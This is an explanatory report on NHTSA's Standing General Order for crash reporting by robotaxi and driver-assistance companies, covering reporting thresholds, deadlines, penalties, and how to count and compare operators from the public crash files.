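# Federal crash reporting for robotaxis: what NHTSA's Standing General Order requires and how far it lets operators be compared

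## What the Order is, who must report and which robotaxi companies it covers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator within the US Department of Transportation, issued Standing General Order 2021-01 (the "Order") on 29 June 2021. Companies named in the Order must report certain crashes on US public roads in which an automated driving system, or a system that shares the driving with a person, was running at the time or in the 30 seconds before. These companies include the operators of robotaxis, which are cars for hire that software drives. NHTSA posts the reports on its website every month, after removing personal details and material that companies claim as confidential. Because every operator fills in the same form, people often use the reports to rank robotaxi companies.

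NHTSA has amended the Order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. It issued the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. This version took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts three years from its issue date. Broadly, a company must report a more serious crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it, and certain less serious crashes involving automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month.

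### NHTSA's role and its legal power

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA checks vehicles afterwards and does not license them before sale. The original text of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) describes two federal routes to the road for self-driving vehicles. A manufacturer can certify a vehicle that meets all the standards, or rely on a statutory exception or exemption for one that does not. State and local laws also apply.

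Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a fixed steering wheel or pedals, is a recent case. Tesla certified the car itself and put the first few into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of the technical data behind that certification the same day.

Much of NHTSA's work therefore concerns vehicles already in use. It looks for safety defects, and a manufacturer whose product has one must notify the agency and recall the product. NHTSA treats automated driving systems, including their software, as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Act, so a driving program can have a legal defect just as an air bag can. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled software that might drive onto a flooded road, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a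 Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists the recalled product as 3,791 units of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

The Act gives NHTSA wide powers to demand the information it needs to find defects. The Order rests on 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), under which NHTSA may "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". It binds only the companies to which NHTSA has formally delivered, or "served", it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of as much as $27,874 for each day that each violation lasts. The total for a related series of violations cannot exceed $139,356,994.

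A federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects this kind of information from the public. NHTSA's *Request for Emergency Processing of Information Collection Request* (2021) is dated 28 June 2021, one day before the Order. NHTSA has since had to renew that approval, most recently in 2026, and plans to write the Order into its permanent regulations.

### Levels of automation, and who is in charge of the car

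NHTSA takes its vocabulary from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), whose standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do | Place in the Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive | Outside it |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed, but not both at once | Stay fully engaged in driving | Outside it |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Stay fully engaged in driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
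| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in some circumstances | Be ready to take over when the system asks | Automated driving system |
| 4 | Performs the whole driving task in certain circumstances, with no driver on standby | Nothing, within those circumstances | Automated driving system |
| 5 | Performs the whole driving task everywhere | Nothing | Automated driving system |

An automated driving system (ADS) is a system of Level 3, 4 or 5. NHTSA also counts a prototype as an ADS if its developer intends the finished product to be one, and it counts a system whether or not a human supervises it. A test car with an employee supervising at the wheel therefore falls under the ADS rules if the company is building it to drive alone. A private car with a Level 2 system falls under the narrower Level 2 rules, which leave out many minor crashes, even though its driver may be doing much the same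 job.

Companies reporting under earlier versions of the Order sometimes classed a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, according to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The agency says it is working with them to correct the records.

Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its developer intends it to work. These can include geography, time of day, weather and type of road. The area where an operator actually runs its cars should lie inside the ODD, and that area can change quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported an expansion in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within one week of October. The next month, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, as *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California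 bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported. A company's crashes before and after such a change come from different mixes of roads.

A safety monitor is an employee in the vehicle who can intervene. In driverless operation, nobody in the vehicle has that responsibility, though passengers may be aboard. A remote operator, in the strict sense, drives the vehicle from elsewhere, which is rare. Remote staff at companies such as Waymo generally respond to requests from the ADS or suggest a path while the ADS keeps driving. The SAE standard calls the first function remote driving and the second remote assistance. The trade press often uses "teleoperator" for both kinds of staff, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, counted teleoperators among the things Waymo needs in order to expand. Because the Order counts ADS use within the 30 seconds before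 a crash, a collision shortly after a person takes over can still count as an ADS crash.

One company may run cars with and without human monitors at the same time. Waymo wrote in *From the road* (2026), a company post of 8 July, that it was about to remove the human specialist from behind the wheel in four new cities just as it began driving its newest model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present. The Order treats both as ADS driving, so a reader who compares two operators by their ADS reports may be comparing cars that have an attentive employee aboard with cars that have none.

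### Why NHTSA issued the Order

NHTSA already had an early warning reporting scheme before June 2021, but it was a poor fit for automated vehicles. The agency described the gaps in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a justification it prepared for the budget office in 2026. Manufacturers filed only once a quarter. They had to report a death only if somebody was already claiming that a defect had played a part, and small manufacturers did not have to report injuries at all. The reports did not identify which vehicles had an ADS or a Level 2 system. Companies that operated automated vehicles without manufacturing them generally did not have to file. NHTSA also learned of crashes outside this scheme, but the information it received promptly was limited and varied by manufacturer.

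Quarterly reports were also too slow to keep up with over-the-air software updates, since the version involved in a January crash could be replaced by April. And NHTSA wanted to investigate crashes while the evidence was still usable.

In the original Order, NHTSA explained why it thought the technology needed closer monitoring. An ADS might misread its sensors or respond wrongly to what it detected, and its ODD might itself create danger. NHTSA was also concerned that Level 2 systems divide responsibility between car and driver in an unfamiliar way, and that drivers may rely on them too much. It cited a 1977 federal appeals court ruling against General Motors for the principle that the Safety Act exists to prevent serious injuries, so the agency need not wait for injuries to occur before looking for defects.

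Every version of the Order has had the same stated purpose, which is to find out whether manufacturers are keeping their vehicles and equipment free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk, and recalling them when they are not. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA called the Order "an early-warning mechanism" and wrote that it is not currently a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards of the various technologies. Some commenters had proposed collecting broader data. NHTSA answered that adding fleet mileage would change the focus of the reports and the burden of making them, and that it could ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation.

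This purpose explains much about the form. A description of the crash is enough for an investigator to decide whether to follow up on a report. Comparing two companies also requires knowing how far each fleet drove, but the Order does not require companies to report distance or the number of vehicles they run.

### Who must report

NHTSA served the first version on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The number later rose to about 114 and stood at 106 in May 2026. Three sorts of company are on the list:

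- vehicle makers, from Ford and Toyota to Ferrari, and makers of heavy trucks such as Daimler
- developers and suppliers of driving systems and their components, among them NVIDIA, Mobileye and Bosch
- operators, the businesses that run ADS vehicles on public roads, including transport contractors such as Transdev

A company can be both a manufacturer and an operator. The agency estimates that about 67 companies a year will report ADS crashes and about 43 will report Level 2 crashes. It has told a limited number of companies on the list that they need not report for now because they are not doing anything the Order covers. Private owners, independent car dealers and government bodies do not have to report.

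The Order's list of companies has changed with the industry. Apple, Argo AI, the ride-hailing company Lyft, and Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi business, were on the 2021 list but not the 2025 one. Uber, Lyft's competitor, is on neither. When a passenger orders a robotaxi through a ride-hailing app, the company that makes or operates the car is responsible for reporting a crash.

Often more than one company qualifies as a reporting entity, for instance when one firm develops the system and a contractor runs the vehicles. Under the third version of the Order, only one of them has to report, unless another has materially different information. The company named on a report may therefore not be the one passengers would recognise.

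### The robotaxi operators in late 2026

The Order does not require companies to report fleet sizes, so the numbers come from other sources, such as recalls, audits and company announcements. Waymo's are the best documented. In July 2026 its driverless service covered 11 cities: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco (Quartz, 2026, citing the *Denver Gazette*). Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, bringing its count to 14, although it at first admitted riders there in stages (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Las Vegas came next (KSL, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*). These cars carry the public without a safety monitor on board.

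The recall letter of 11 May 2026 listed 3,791 Waymo driving systems. By 30 November Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gave the company's entire driverless fleet as 4,488. If each system sits in one car, the fleet grew by about 18 per cent in under seven months. It may soon grow much faster. In October Stumpf relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, though the November count was well short of the first target. The split between cities is less certain because Waymo does not publish it, but Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, passed on Bloomberg's estimate.

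Tesla's status is less clear. Late in 2025 its robotaxis in Austin still had safety operators in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch* (2025). The Cybercab service that started there in September 2026 uses a different vehicle, with no fixed wheel or pedals that a monitor on board could use to take over. NHTSA's audit covers an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs, but only a small number were in commercial service when it opened, and Tesla told the agency that it would add vehicles and places gradually.

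Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its vehicle from the start as a robotaxi. It began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and was preparing later that autumn to offer them in San Francisco to members of an early-rider programme.

NHTSA has also served the Order on Avride and May Mobility, two smaller robotaxi companies. Avride grew out of the self-driving group of the Russian internet company Yandex. NHTSA served that group in 2021 at the same Newburyport, Massachusetts, address it now lists for Avride. May Mobility has been on the list of companies served from the beginning, as have Motional and Nuro, two other developers of automated vehicles.

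## What counts as a reportable crash

All the companies on NHTSA's list apply the same test to decide whether to report a crash. NHTSA sets it out in the Third Amended Order, the current version, as a list of definitions and three numbered requests. The crash must have happened on a publicly accessible US road and involved one of the company's vehicles. The automated system must have been engaged at the time or shortly before, and the company must have what the Order calls notice. If these conditions are met, the consequences of the crash, and sometimes who hit whom, determine whether the company must report within five days, report the following month, or not report at all.

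### Crash and subject vehicle

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in any damage, injury or death. The definition sets no minimum severity, so a scratch counts as damage and an unproven complaint of neck pain counts as an alleged injury.

An event without an impact falls outside the definition, however serious it is. Suppose a robotaxi brakes so hard that a passenger breaks a wrist against the seat in front, but the car touches nothing outside. Under the definition's wording, this is not a crash, and the operator does not have to report it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA rejected adding near misses, saying it would increase the burden on companies. The agency can still learn of such events from complaints or the press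 and open a defect investigation in response.

But a vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything if it contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's collision "by steering, braking, acceleration, or other operational performance". If a robotaxi stops abruptly in its lane and the driver behind swerves into a wall, the robotaxi is involved. It is still involved if that driver only claims that it stopped without reason, even if the operator's engineers conclude otherwise from their own data.

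NHTSA has kept this definition since 2021 on the grounds that it is "both broad and objective" and spares companies subjective decisions about what qualifies. That is fair for contact, since a robotaxi's sensors usually record an impact. Whether a robotaxi contributed to a crash is harder to judge. If two cars collide near a robotaxi that has paused at a junction, and nobody blames the robotaxi, the operator must decide whether the pause played a part. Two careful operators could answer differently, and the one that took the broader view would have more crashes in the public file.

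The crash must also involve a "subject vehicle", which is defined differently for each type of company. For a vehicle manufacturer, it is any vehicle the company made, imported or operated that has an ADS or a Level 2 system. For a supplier, it is any vehicle that has either kind of system and contains the supplier's equipment, including software. For an operator, it is only an ADS vehicle that the company is operating. One robotaxi can therefore be a subject vehicle for its manufacturer, its software developer and its operator at the same time.

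The Order covers crashes on publicly accessible roads in the United States and its territories, but NHTSA does not define "publicly accessible". Closed test tracks are presumably excluded, but it is less clear whether the Order covers supermarket car parks, where robotaxis often pick people up.

### Engaged within 30 seconds

For a crash to be reportable, the ADS must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A crash meets this condition even if a safety monitor took over from the ADS 12 seconds before the car hit a parked van.

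According to NHTSA, the window allows for the time a handover takes and for "mode confusion", meaning uncertainty about whether the person or the system is in control. The agency has also kept the window the same length so that it can compare trends with those under earlier versions of the Order.

"Engaged" includes failed attempts to switch the system on. If a driver presses the button, the system fails to turn on, and the car drifts off the road 15 seconds later, the crash meets the engagement test even though the system never drove. This makes sense for an agency looking for defects, because a driver who didn't notice the failure may have believed the car was steering itself.

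The window concerns timing and has little to do with fault. If a monitor takes over from an ADS that was driving well and then hits a kerb, the crash still counts. An ADS might also stop in an awkward place and disengage. If another car hits the stationary vehicle a minute later, the crash falls outside the Order, unless somebody tried to re-engage the system in the meantime. The same collision would have fallen inside the Order if the software had stayed engaged, so the result can depend on how a developer has designed its system to behave after a stop.

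### Notice

A company has notice of a crash when it receives information about it from any source, internal or external, and in any form, even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA gives vehicle data, test reports, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits as examples. If a passenger writes that an ambulance took a friend to hospital after a collision, the operator has notice of the collision and the hospital trip, and must act on both.

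NHTSA set this low threshold to get reports while the evidence is fresh, and it has declined to require independent verification because that would slow reporting. As a result, some reports rest on allegations that later turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

A company's time to report a crash starts when it receives notice of it, even if the company first learns of the crash through a lawsuit a year later. This matters most for crashes that did not involve contact with the robotaxi, since a robotaxi that caused two other cars to collide may have recorded nothing that looked like a collision. A company newly added to the list only has to report crashes it receives notice of at least ten days after NHTSA first serves it with the Order.

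### Request No. 1: the five-day report

Request No. 1 covers the more serious crashes. A company has five calendar days to report a crash that had any of these results:

- a death
- the transport of any person to hospital for medical treatment
- a strike of a vulnerable road user
- the deployment of an air bag
- the towing away of a vehicle, if the subject vehicle has an ADS

NHTSA applies these criteria to everyone and everything in the crash, so an injury or an air bag deployment in another car counts. If a robotaxi is lightly scraped in a four-car pile-up and an air bag deploys in one of the other cars, the operator must file a five-day report.

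The term "vulnerable road user" covers everyone except people inside motor vehicles that have four or more wheels. Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs all count, as do people riding tractors or all-terrain vehicles. So does a robotaxi passenger who has just stepped out onto the road. If one of these people is struck, the crash must be reported regardless of the degree of injury.

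The hospital criterion depends on transport, not on how badly a person was hurt. It covers someone who goes to hospital by ambulance and leaves an hour later with a bandage, but not someone whom paramedics treat at the roadside. Towing is also a rough measure of severity, because a driverless car with a broken sensor may need a tow after a bump that a human driver could have driven home from.

Weekends and holidays do not extend the five days, so a company that receives notice on a Monday must file by Saturday. Until 2025, NHTSA allowed one day for the most serious crashes, but it told the budget office that its own follow-up often began several days later and that most companies contact it directly and at once about particularly noteworthy crashes.

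### Request No. 2: the monthly report

Request No. 2 covers only ADS vehicle crashes that caused property damage and do not fall under Request No. 1. A company must report such a crash if it reasonably expects the damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects $1,000 or less, it must report only if the subject vehicle was the sole vehicle in the crash or struck another vehicle or an object. The report is due on the 15th of the month after the company received notice, or on the next business day if the 15th is a weekend or federal holiday.

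So whether an operator must report a low-damage crash depends on who hit whom. NHTSA designed the rule to exclude many of the incidents in which another car bumps a stationary robotaxi. After reviewing thousands of reports, the agency reasoned that minor "fender benders" were less likely to give it anything to act on. It accepted that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still, but relied on the five-day criteria to catch the severe cases. The exclusion also applies to moving robotaxis. If a human driver clips one and does $600 of damage, the operator does not have to report that crash either.

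Some of the terms leave room for judgement. The $1,000 figure refers to expected damage, but NHTSA does not say whose repair prices companies should use. The figure is not limited to damage to the robotaxi, so it seems to include damage to the other car and to property. NHTSA also does not say what happens if a company expects $800 of damage and then receives a bill for $1,500. When two cars scrape each other while changing lanes, it may be unclear which one struck the other.

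Request No. 2 also leaves out some crashes that injure people. Suppose a car rear-ends a robotaxi, causing $700 of damage and bruising a passenger's shoulder. The operator need not report the crash, because no one died or went to hospital, the damage is below the threshold, and the robotaxi did not strike anything.

### Request No. 3: updates

A company that has filed a five-day report must update it if it receives notice of materially new or different information about any of nine fields on the form:

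- the vehicle identification number
- whether the automated system was engaged
- the source of the information
- the highest severity of injury that anyone has alleged
- the damage to the subject vehicle
- the subject vehicle's movement before the crash
- whether air bags deployed in any vehicle
- what data is available
- the narrative

Updates are due on the 15th of the following month, and each must be complete without referring back to the earlier version. The company must pass on what it learns but, according to NHTSA's web page about the Order, has no duty to look for more. NHTSA expects updates for about 4 per cent of the five-day ADS reports and 9 per cent of the Level 2 ones.

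Request No. 3 does not mention monthly reports. If a robotaxi operator files a monthly report and then learns that a passenger in the other car went to hospital, the better reading is that the crash now falls under Request No. 1 and the operator has five days from learning this to report it.

The table shows how the first two requests apply once a company has established that there was a crash, that the system was engaged and that the company has notice of the crash.

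| Result of the crash | ADS engaged | Level 2 system engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, strike of a vulnerable road user, or air bag deployment | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
| Tow-away, with none of the above | Five calendar days | No report |
| Property damage expected to exceed $1,000, with none of the above | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less; subject vehicle alone, or it struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |
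| Damage of $1,000 or less; another vehicle struck the subject vehicle | No report | No report |

### Six worked cases

In each of the following cases, the crash happened on a public road with the ADS engaged, and the operator knows about it. Unless otherwise stated, nobody was hurt, no air bag deployed and every vehicle drove away.

**A car runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi and causes $800 of damage.** This is a crash because there was an impact and some damage. The operator does not have to report it, because the damage is below the threshold, two vehicles were involved, and the robotaxi did not strike anything.

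If the same collision causes $1,500 of damage, the operator must file a monthly report, due on 15 April whether it learned of the crash on 3 March or 28 March. The robotaxi drove the same way as in the previous case. The other car may simply have been going a little faster or hit a more expensive part of the bumper.

**A robotaxi brushes a bollard.** A $50 paint scrape is enough to require a monthly report. The $1,000 threshold does not exempt the crash, because the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved and it struck an object. If the contact left no mark on the car or the bollard and nobody alleges any damage, the order does not count it as a crash.

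If a robotaxi hits a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist, the operator must report it within five days, but only if the contact counts as a crash. A crash must involve actual or alleged damage or injury. A bent mudguard would qualify, and so would the cyclist saying that an elbow is sore. If the cyclist has no complaint and neither the bicycle nor the car is marked, the operator has nothing to report on a strict reading, though a cautious company might report it anyway.

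NHTSA's text does not settle whether a cyclist who rides into a stationary robotaxi counts as struck. The Order refers to a vulnerable road user who "is struck by any vehicle", and a company could argue that the cyclist struck the car instead.

When a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide, the robotaxi is involved if its steering contributed to the collision, even if it touched neither car. The operator must file a monthly report if the damage to the two cars exceeds $1,000, or a five-day report if either car needs a tow truck. If the damage is only $900 and neither car is towed, the operator does not have to report the crash, because the robotaxi was not the only vehicle involved and did not strike anything. The low-damage rule therefore excludes some crashes in which the automated vehicle was arguably at fault.

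**A remote operator takes over ten seconds before impact.** The ADS was engaged during the 30 seconds before the crash, so the crash counts, and its results determine the reporting deadline. If the robotaxi hit a parked vehicle and did $400 of damage, the company must file a monthly report because the robotaxi struck another vehicle. If the remote operator had been driving for the last 40 seconds, the Order would not cover the crash. If a staff member had only suggested a path and left the ADS to drive, the ADS would have stayed engaged, so the 30-second window would not matter.

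The form may not show which of these happened. In NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data fields on the form companies used before the Third Amended Order took effect, the category for remote staff covers driving, fallback and assistance. A reader would have to look for the difference in the narrative.

### ADS or Level 2

All six cases assume an ADS. If the same car had a Level 2 system, only the cyclist's case would clearly require a report. The case of the swerving car would require one only if it led to something like an air bag deployment or a hospital visit. NHTSA justifies the difference by saying that an ADS performs the whole driving task without a driver's involvement. It expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, 2,615 of them in monthly reports. Nearly half of the ADS crashes in the public file would therefore be of a kind that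 a Level 2 manufacturer does not have to report.

The gap widens further because robotaxi companies watch their fleets closely and normally hear of a crash at once, while makers of Level 2 cars often depend on the driver to tell them. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, who have no duty to report, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on. The agency expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, although carmakers have fitted these systems to millions of vehicles.

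A system's design determines which of the two categories it falls into, whether or not a person is at the wheel. The developer of a supervised test car must therefore report a scraped bollard, but the maker of a private car with driver assistance does not have to.

Tesla has run a service on each side of this line. Its California service has a human driver at the wheel. In comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services in the state, Tesla wrote that it tells these riders their trip will use its Level 2 system, FSD (Supervised). In a later filing to the commission, Tesla (2026) described its Austin service as an "autonomous rideshare service" that has operated since June 2025 with the support of remote operators.

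Before its Austin service opened, Tesla had filed only Level 2 reports because it had no system that qualified as an ADS, despite the name "Full Self-Driving". Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents* put those reports in the thousands. In Austin, Tesla moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat and began to file ADS reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’*. The Order applies to an ADS or a prototype of one wherever the supervisor sits. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes from a service that had started with about a dozen cars.

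Suppose a Tesla carrying a paying passenger scrapes a parked car and does $3,000 of damage. In Austin, Tesla must file a monthly report. In San Francisco, with FSD (Supervised) engaged and a driver at the wheel, it doesn't have to report the crash. If a tow truck then removes the parked car, Tesla must file a five-day report for the Austin crash but still doesn't have to report the San Francisco one. Both crashes would appear in the public data only if they led to something like a hospital visit or an air bag deployment, and NHTSA would still list them in separate files, with the San Francisco crash among those of privately owned cars.

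A count of ADS reports therefore cannot be a count of Tesla's ride-hailing crashes. NHTSA says the requirements apply in the same way whether or not a vehicle carries paying passengers. The agency declined to write special rules for commercial ride-hailing, which would have meant a larger overhaul of the system.

The definition could also be awkward for a company that sells a supervised system to the public and hopes to make it unsupervised. A prototype counts as an ADS if its developer intends it to work as one "in its mature form", but the Order does not say how to decide whether a product on sale is a finished Level 2 system or an early version of an ADS. The answer depends heavily on how the developer describes its plans.

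Some vehicles can run either an ADS or a Level 2 system. Under the 2025 guide to the data fields, companies were to record the highest-level system engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. If a car switched from ADS to Level 2 driving 20 seconds before an impact, the company would record an ADS crash.

### When several companies are involved

A fleet contractor may run a shuttle that a carmaker built and a software firm automated. If all three are on NHTSA's list and hear of a crash, they now normally need to file only one report between them. NHTSA told the budget office that duplicate reports had added little to its investigations and had sometimes confused staff, who could not tell at once that a second report concerned a crash they already knew about.

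Each of the other companies must still report the crash or make sure that another appropriate company has done so. If the contractor in the example does not report it, the software firm is not excused by the fact that the contractor was running the vehicle. A company that learns of a crash solely from another company's report under the Order, and has nothing materially different to add, does not have notice. If it later learns of the crash from any other source, such as its own vehicle data, its duty starts on that date.

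A crash can warrant two reports if the companies involved hold materially different information about it. For example, a contractor might report that its employee had been driving for a full minute before the impact, while the developer's logs show that the ADS was engaged until eight seconds before. The developer should then file as well. NHTSA encourages the second company to include the first report's identification number in its narrative so that the agency can connect the two.

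### Penalties

A company that lacks some of the facts must still submit what it has by the deadline and explain any gaps. Sending NHTSA a question about the form does not extend the deadline.

At the maximum daily penalty given in the previous section, fines for one missing report would take nearly 5,000 days to reach the ceiling of about $139 million. If each missing report is a separate violation, an operator that failed to file a hundred reports would reach the ceiling in 50 days. NHTSA must adjust both limits every year.

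The agency can also refer a company to the US Department of Justice, which can bring a civil action to compel the company to respond. The Third Amended Order replaced the earlier versions but did not cancel obligations under them, so NHTSA may still penalise a company for a report that was late or untruthful under the 2021 or 2023 rules, even if the new Order would not require that report.

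## Counting the public reports

NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable spreadsheets. Each row is one version of one company's report, so a single crash can take up several rows. A reader must remove the extra rows before counting crashes by operator. The reader must also separate reports from before and after 16 June 2025, because the third version of the Order changed which crashes companies had to report.

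### The three files

NHTSA sorts the reports by the type of system the company says was engaged. One file holds ADS crashes, another holds Level 2 crashes, and a third, labelled "Other", holds reports in which the company did not state the type. All three files begin with reports submitted on 16 June 2025. Older reports are in an archive, which has a different layout because the earlier form was longer.

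One monthly release ran to 15 May 2026, and by late November readers could also see reports of crashes in September and October.

Each row names the reporting company and gives the make, model and year of the vehicle, the month of the crash, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and the narrative. Most of this appears just as the company submitted it. NHTSA generates only five entries itself:

- the Report ID, which stays the same when a company updates a report
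- the Report Version, which goes up by one with each update
- the Report Submission Date
- the Same Incident ID, which links reports of the same crash
- the Same Vehicle ID, which links crashes that involved the same vehicle

The two linking codes make up for some of what NHTSA withholds. The agency removes the last six of the 17 characters in a vehicle identification number, gives the month of the crash but not the day, and blanks out details that could identify a person. Without the codes, a reader could not match reports of the same crash by date and street. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative. Losing the narrative is the most serious problem for counting, because it is often the only way to settle a doubtful row.

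Each release is about a month behind, judging by the log that NHTSA kept for the older files. Monthly reports for September are due on 15 October, so a file that ends on that date should contain nearly all the September crashes that companies knew about by the end of September. For October, it can contain only the five-day reports from the first two weeks and any monthly reports filed early. The last month in a file will therefore usually appear to have few crashes, and those will look unusually severe.

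The log also records errors in the published data. A fault in NHTSA's system left a report that Zoox submitted in February 2023 out of that month's release, and the report appeared a month later. Until March 2023, a few companies, including Kia and Lucid, appeared under more than one name, which would have split their totals. For a time in 2023, different versions of the same report could end up in different files. Since November 2023, NHTSA has kept all versions of a report together, in the file where the latest version belongs.

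### From rows to crashes

This invented example has eight rows. Company A operates robotaxis, company B develops the software for A's cars, and company C operates its own fleet.

| Row | File | Report ID | Version | Company | Same Incident ID | System engaged | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADS | 101 | 1 | A | K1 | ADS | Tow-away |
| 2 | ADS | 101 | 2 | A | K1 | ADS | Hospital |
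| 3 | ADS | 205 | 1 | B | K1 | ADS | Tow-away |
| 4 | ADS | 102 | 1 | A | K2 | ADS | Damage only |
| 5 | ADS | 206 | 1 | B | (blank) | ADS | Damage only |
| 6 | Level 2 | 310 | 1 | C | K3 | ADS | Air bag |
| 7 | Level 2 | 310 | 2 | C | K3 | Level 2 | Air bag |
| 8 | Other | 311 | 1 | C | K4 | Unknown | Tow-away |

**The count includes only the latest version of each report.** Company A updated report 101, so row 2 replaces row 1. Row 7 likewise replaces row 6. Six reports remain.

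**Reports of the same crash are merged.** Rows 2 and 3 share a Same Incident ID, so they describe one crash. Row 5 has no ID. NHTSA warns that the ID may be missing or wrong, or may differ between versions of a report, when a company has omitted or mistyped information such as the vehicle identification number. The reader then has to compare the month, city, time of day and narratives. Suppose company B's narrative in row 5 mentions report 102. Row 5 then describes the same crash as row 4, and four crashes remain.

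Matching reports by time needs some care because a report may not use local time. The Machine Record, an online registry of incidents involving automated machines, reproduces many of the reports. One of them, in the entry *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, gives the time of an October 2026 crash in Atlanta in Pacific time, three hours behind local time.

**System engaged.** Company C first reported crash K3 as an ADS crash and then corrected the entry to Level 2, so K3 is not counted. A reader who searched all three files for "ADS" before removing old versions would have kept row 6 and wrongly counted the crash. For row 8, the reader has to check the narrative. If a safety monitor took over from the ADS ten seconds before the impact, K4 is an ADS crash. If the narrative is unclear, it is better to list the crash as unknown than to guess. NHTSA leaves such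 reports out of its charts.

If the narrative settles it, there are three ADS crashes, two for company A and one for company C. Counting rows in the ADS file would have given five, with three for A, two for B and none for C.

Two choices remain. The first is which severity to use for crash K1, since rows 2 and 3 give different ones, probably because company B never heard about the hospital visit. It is sensible to use the higher one, because the form is meant to record the highest severity anyone has alleged. The second is which company to count the crash against. The reporting company may be a supplier or contractor, and the archive has a separate column for the company operating the vehicle.

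Readers who want to separate driverless crashes from those with a safety monitor aboard can use the archive's column for the person responsible for driving, which has values such as in-vehicle, remote and none, but companies do not always fill it in correctly. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In two of them, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the narrative and not in the relevant field.

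### Four versions of the Order

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original Order of June 2021 after about six weeks, taking effect on 12 August 2021. On the same day, the agency opened the web portal that companies still use to file reports.

Under these early rules, a company had one day to report a serious crash and then had to file again ten days after receiving notice. NHTSA (2021) explained to the budget office that it wanted prompt notice but expected companies to know little on the first day. The second report used the same form and did not have to contain anything new. A serious crash from this period should therefore have at least two rows in the archive, while a minor crash may have only one. Counting rows overstates both the number of crashes and their average severity.

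Every company with a part in the vehicle also had to report. Auto Innovators (2021), a trade association of carmakers, gave the example of a car with a camera, a radar and processors from three suppliers. If it crashed with its Level 2 system engaged, the carmaker and each supplier would have to file. With a ten-day follow-up from each company, one serious crash could produce eight rows.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on 15 May 2023. It kept the one-day deadline for reporting crashes that involved a death, hospital transport or a vulnerable road user. Companies now had five days to report other crashes with an air bag deployment or a tow-away. All remaining ADS crashes went into the monthly reports, regardless of how minor the damage was or who hit whom.

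The second version also required every company to file each month, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. It named 114 companies, which makes at least 1,368 filings a year without any crashes. The archive's data dictionary lists these empty filings as a possible report type, so readers should filter them out before counting crash reports.

The third version took effect on 16 June 2025. The table sets out how the rules changed.

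| | August 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to hospital | One day | One day | Five days |
| Vulnerable road user | One day, if involved | One day, if involved | Five days, if struck |
| Air bag deployment | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | One day | Five days | Five days, ADS only |
| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Monthly, with many low-damage crashes left out |
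| Follow-up to a serious crash | Required at ten days | Required at ten days for one-day reports | Only if the company learns something new |
| Several companies with the same crash | Each reports | Each reports | Normally one reports |
| Nothing to report | Monthly confirmation | Monthly confirmation | No filing |

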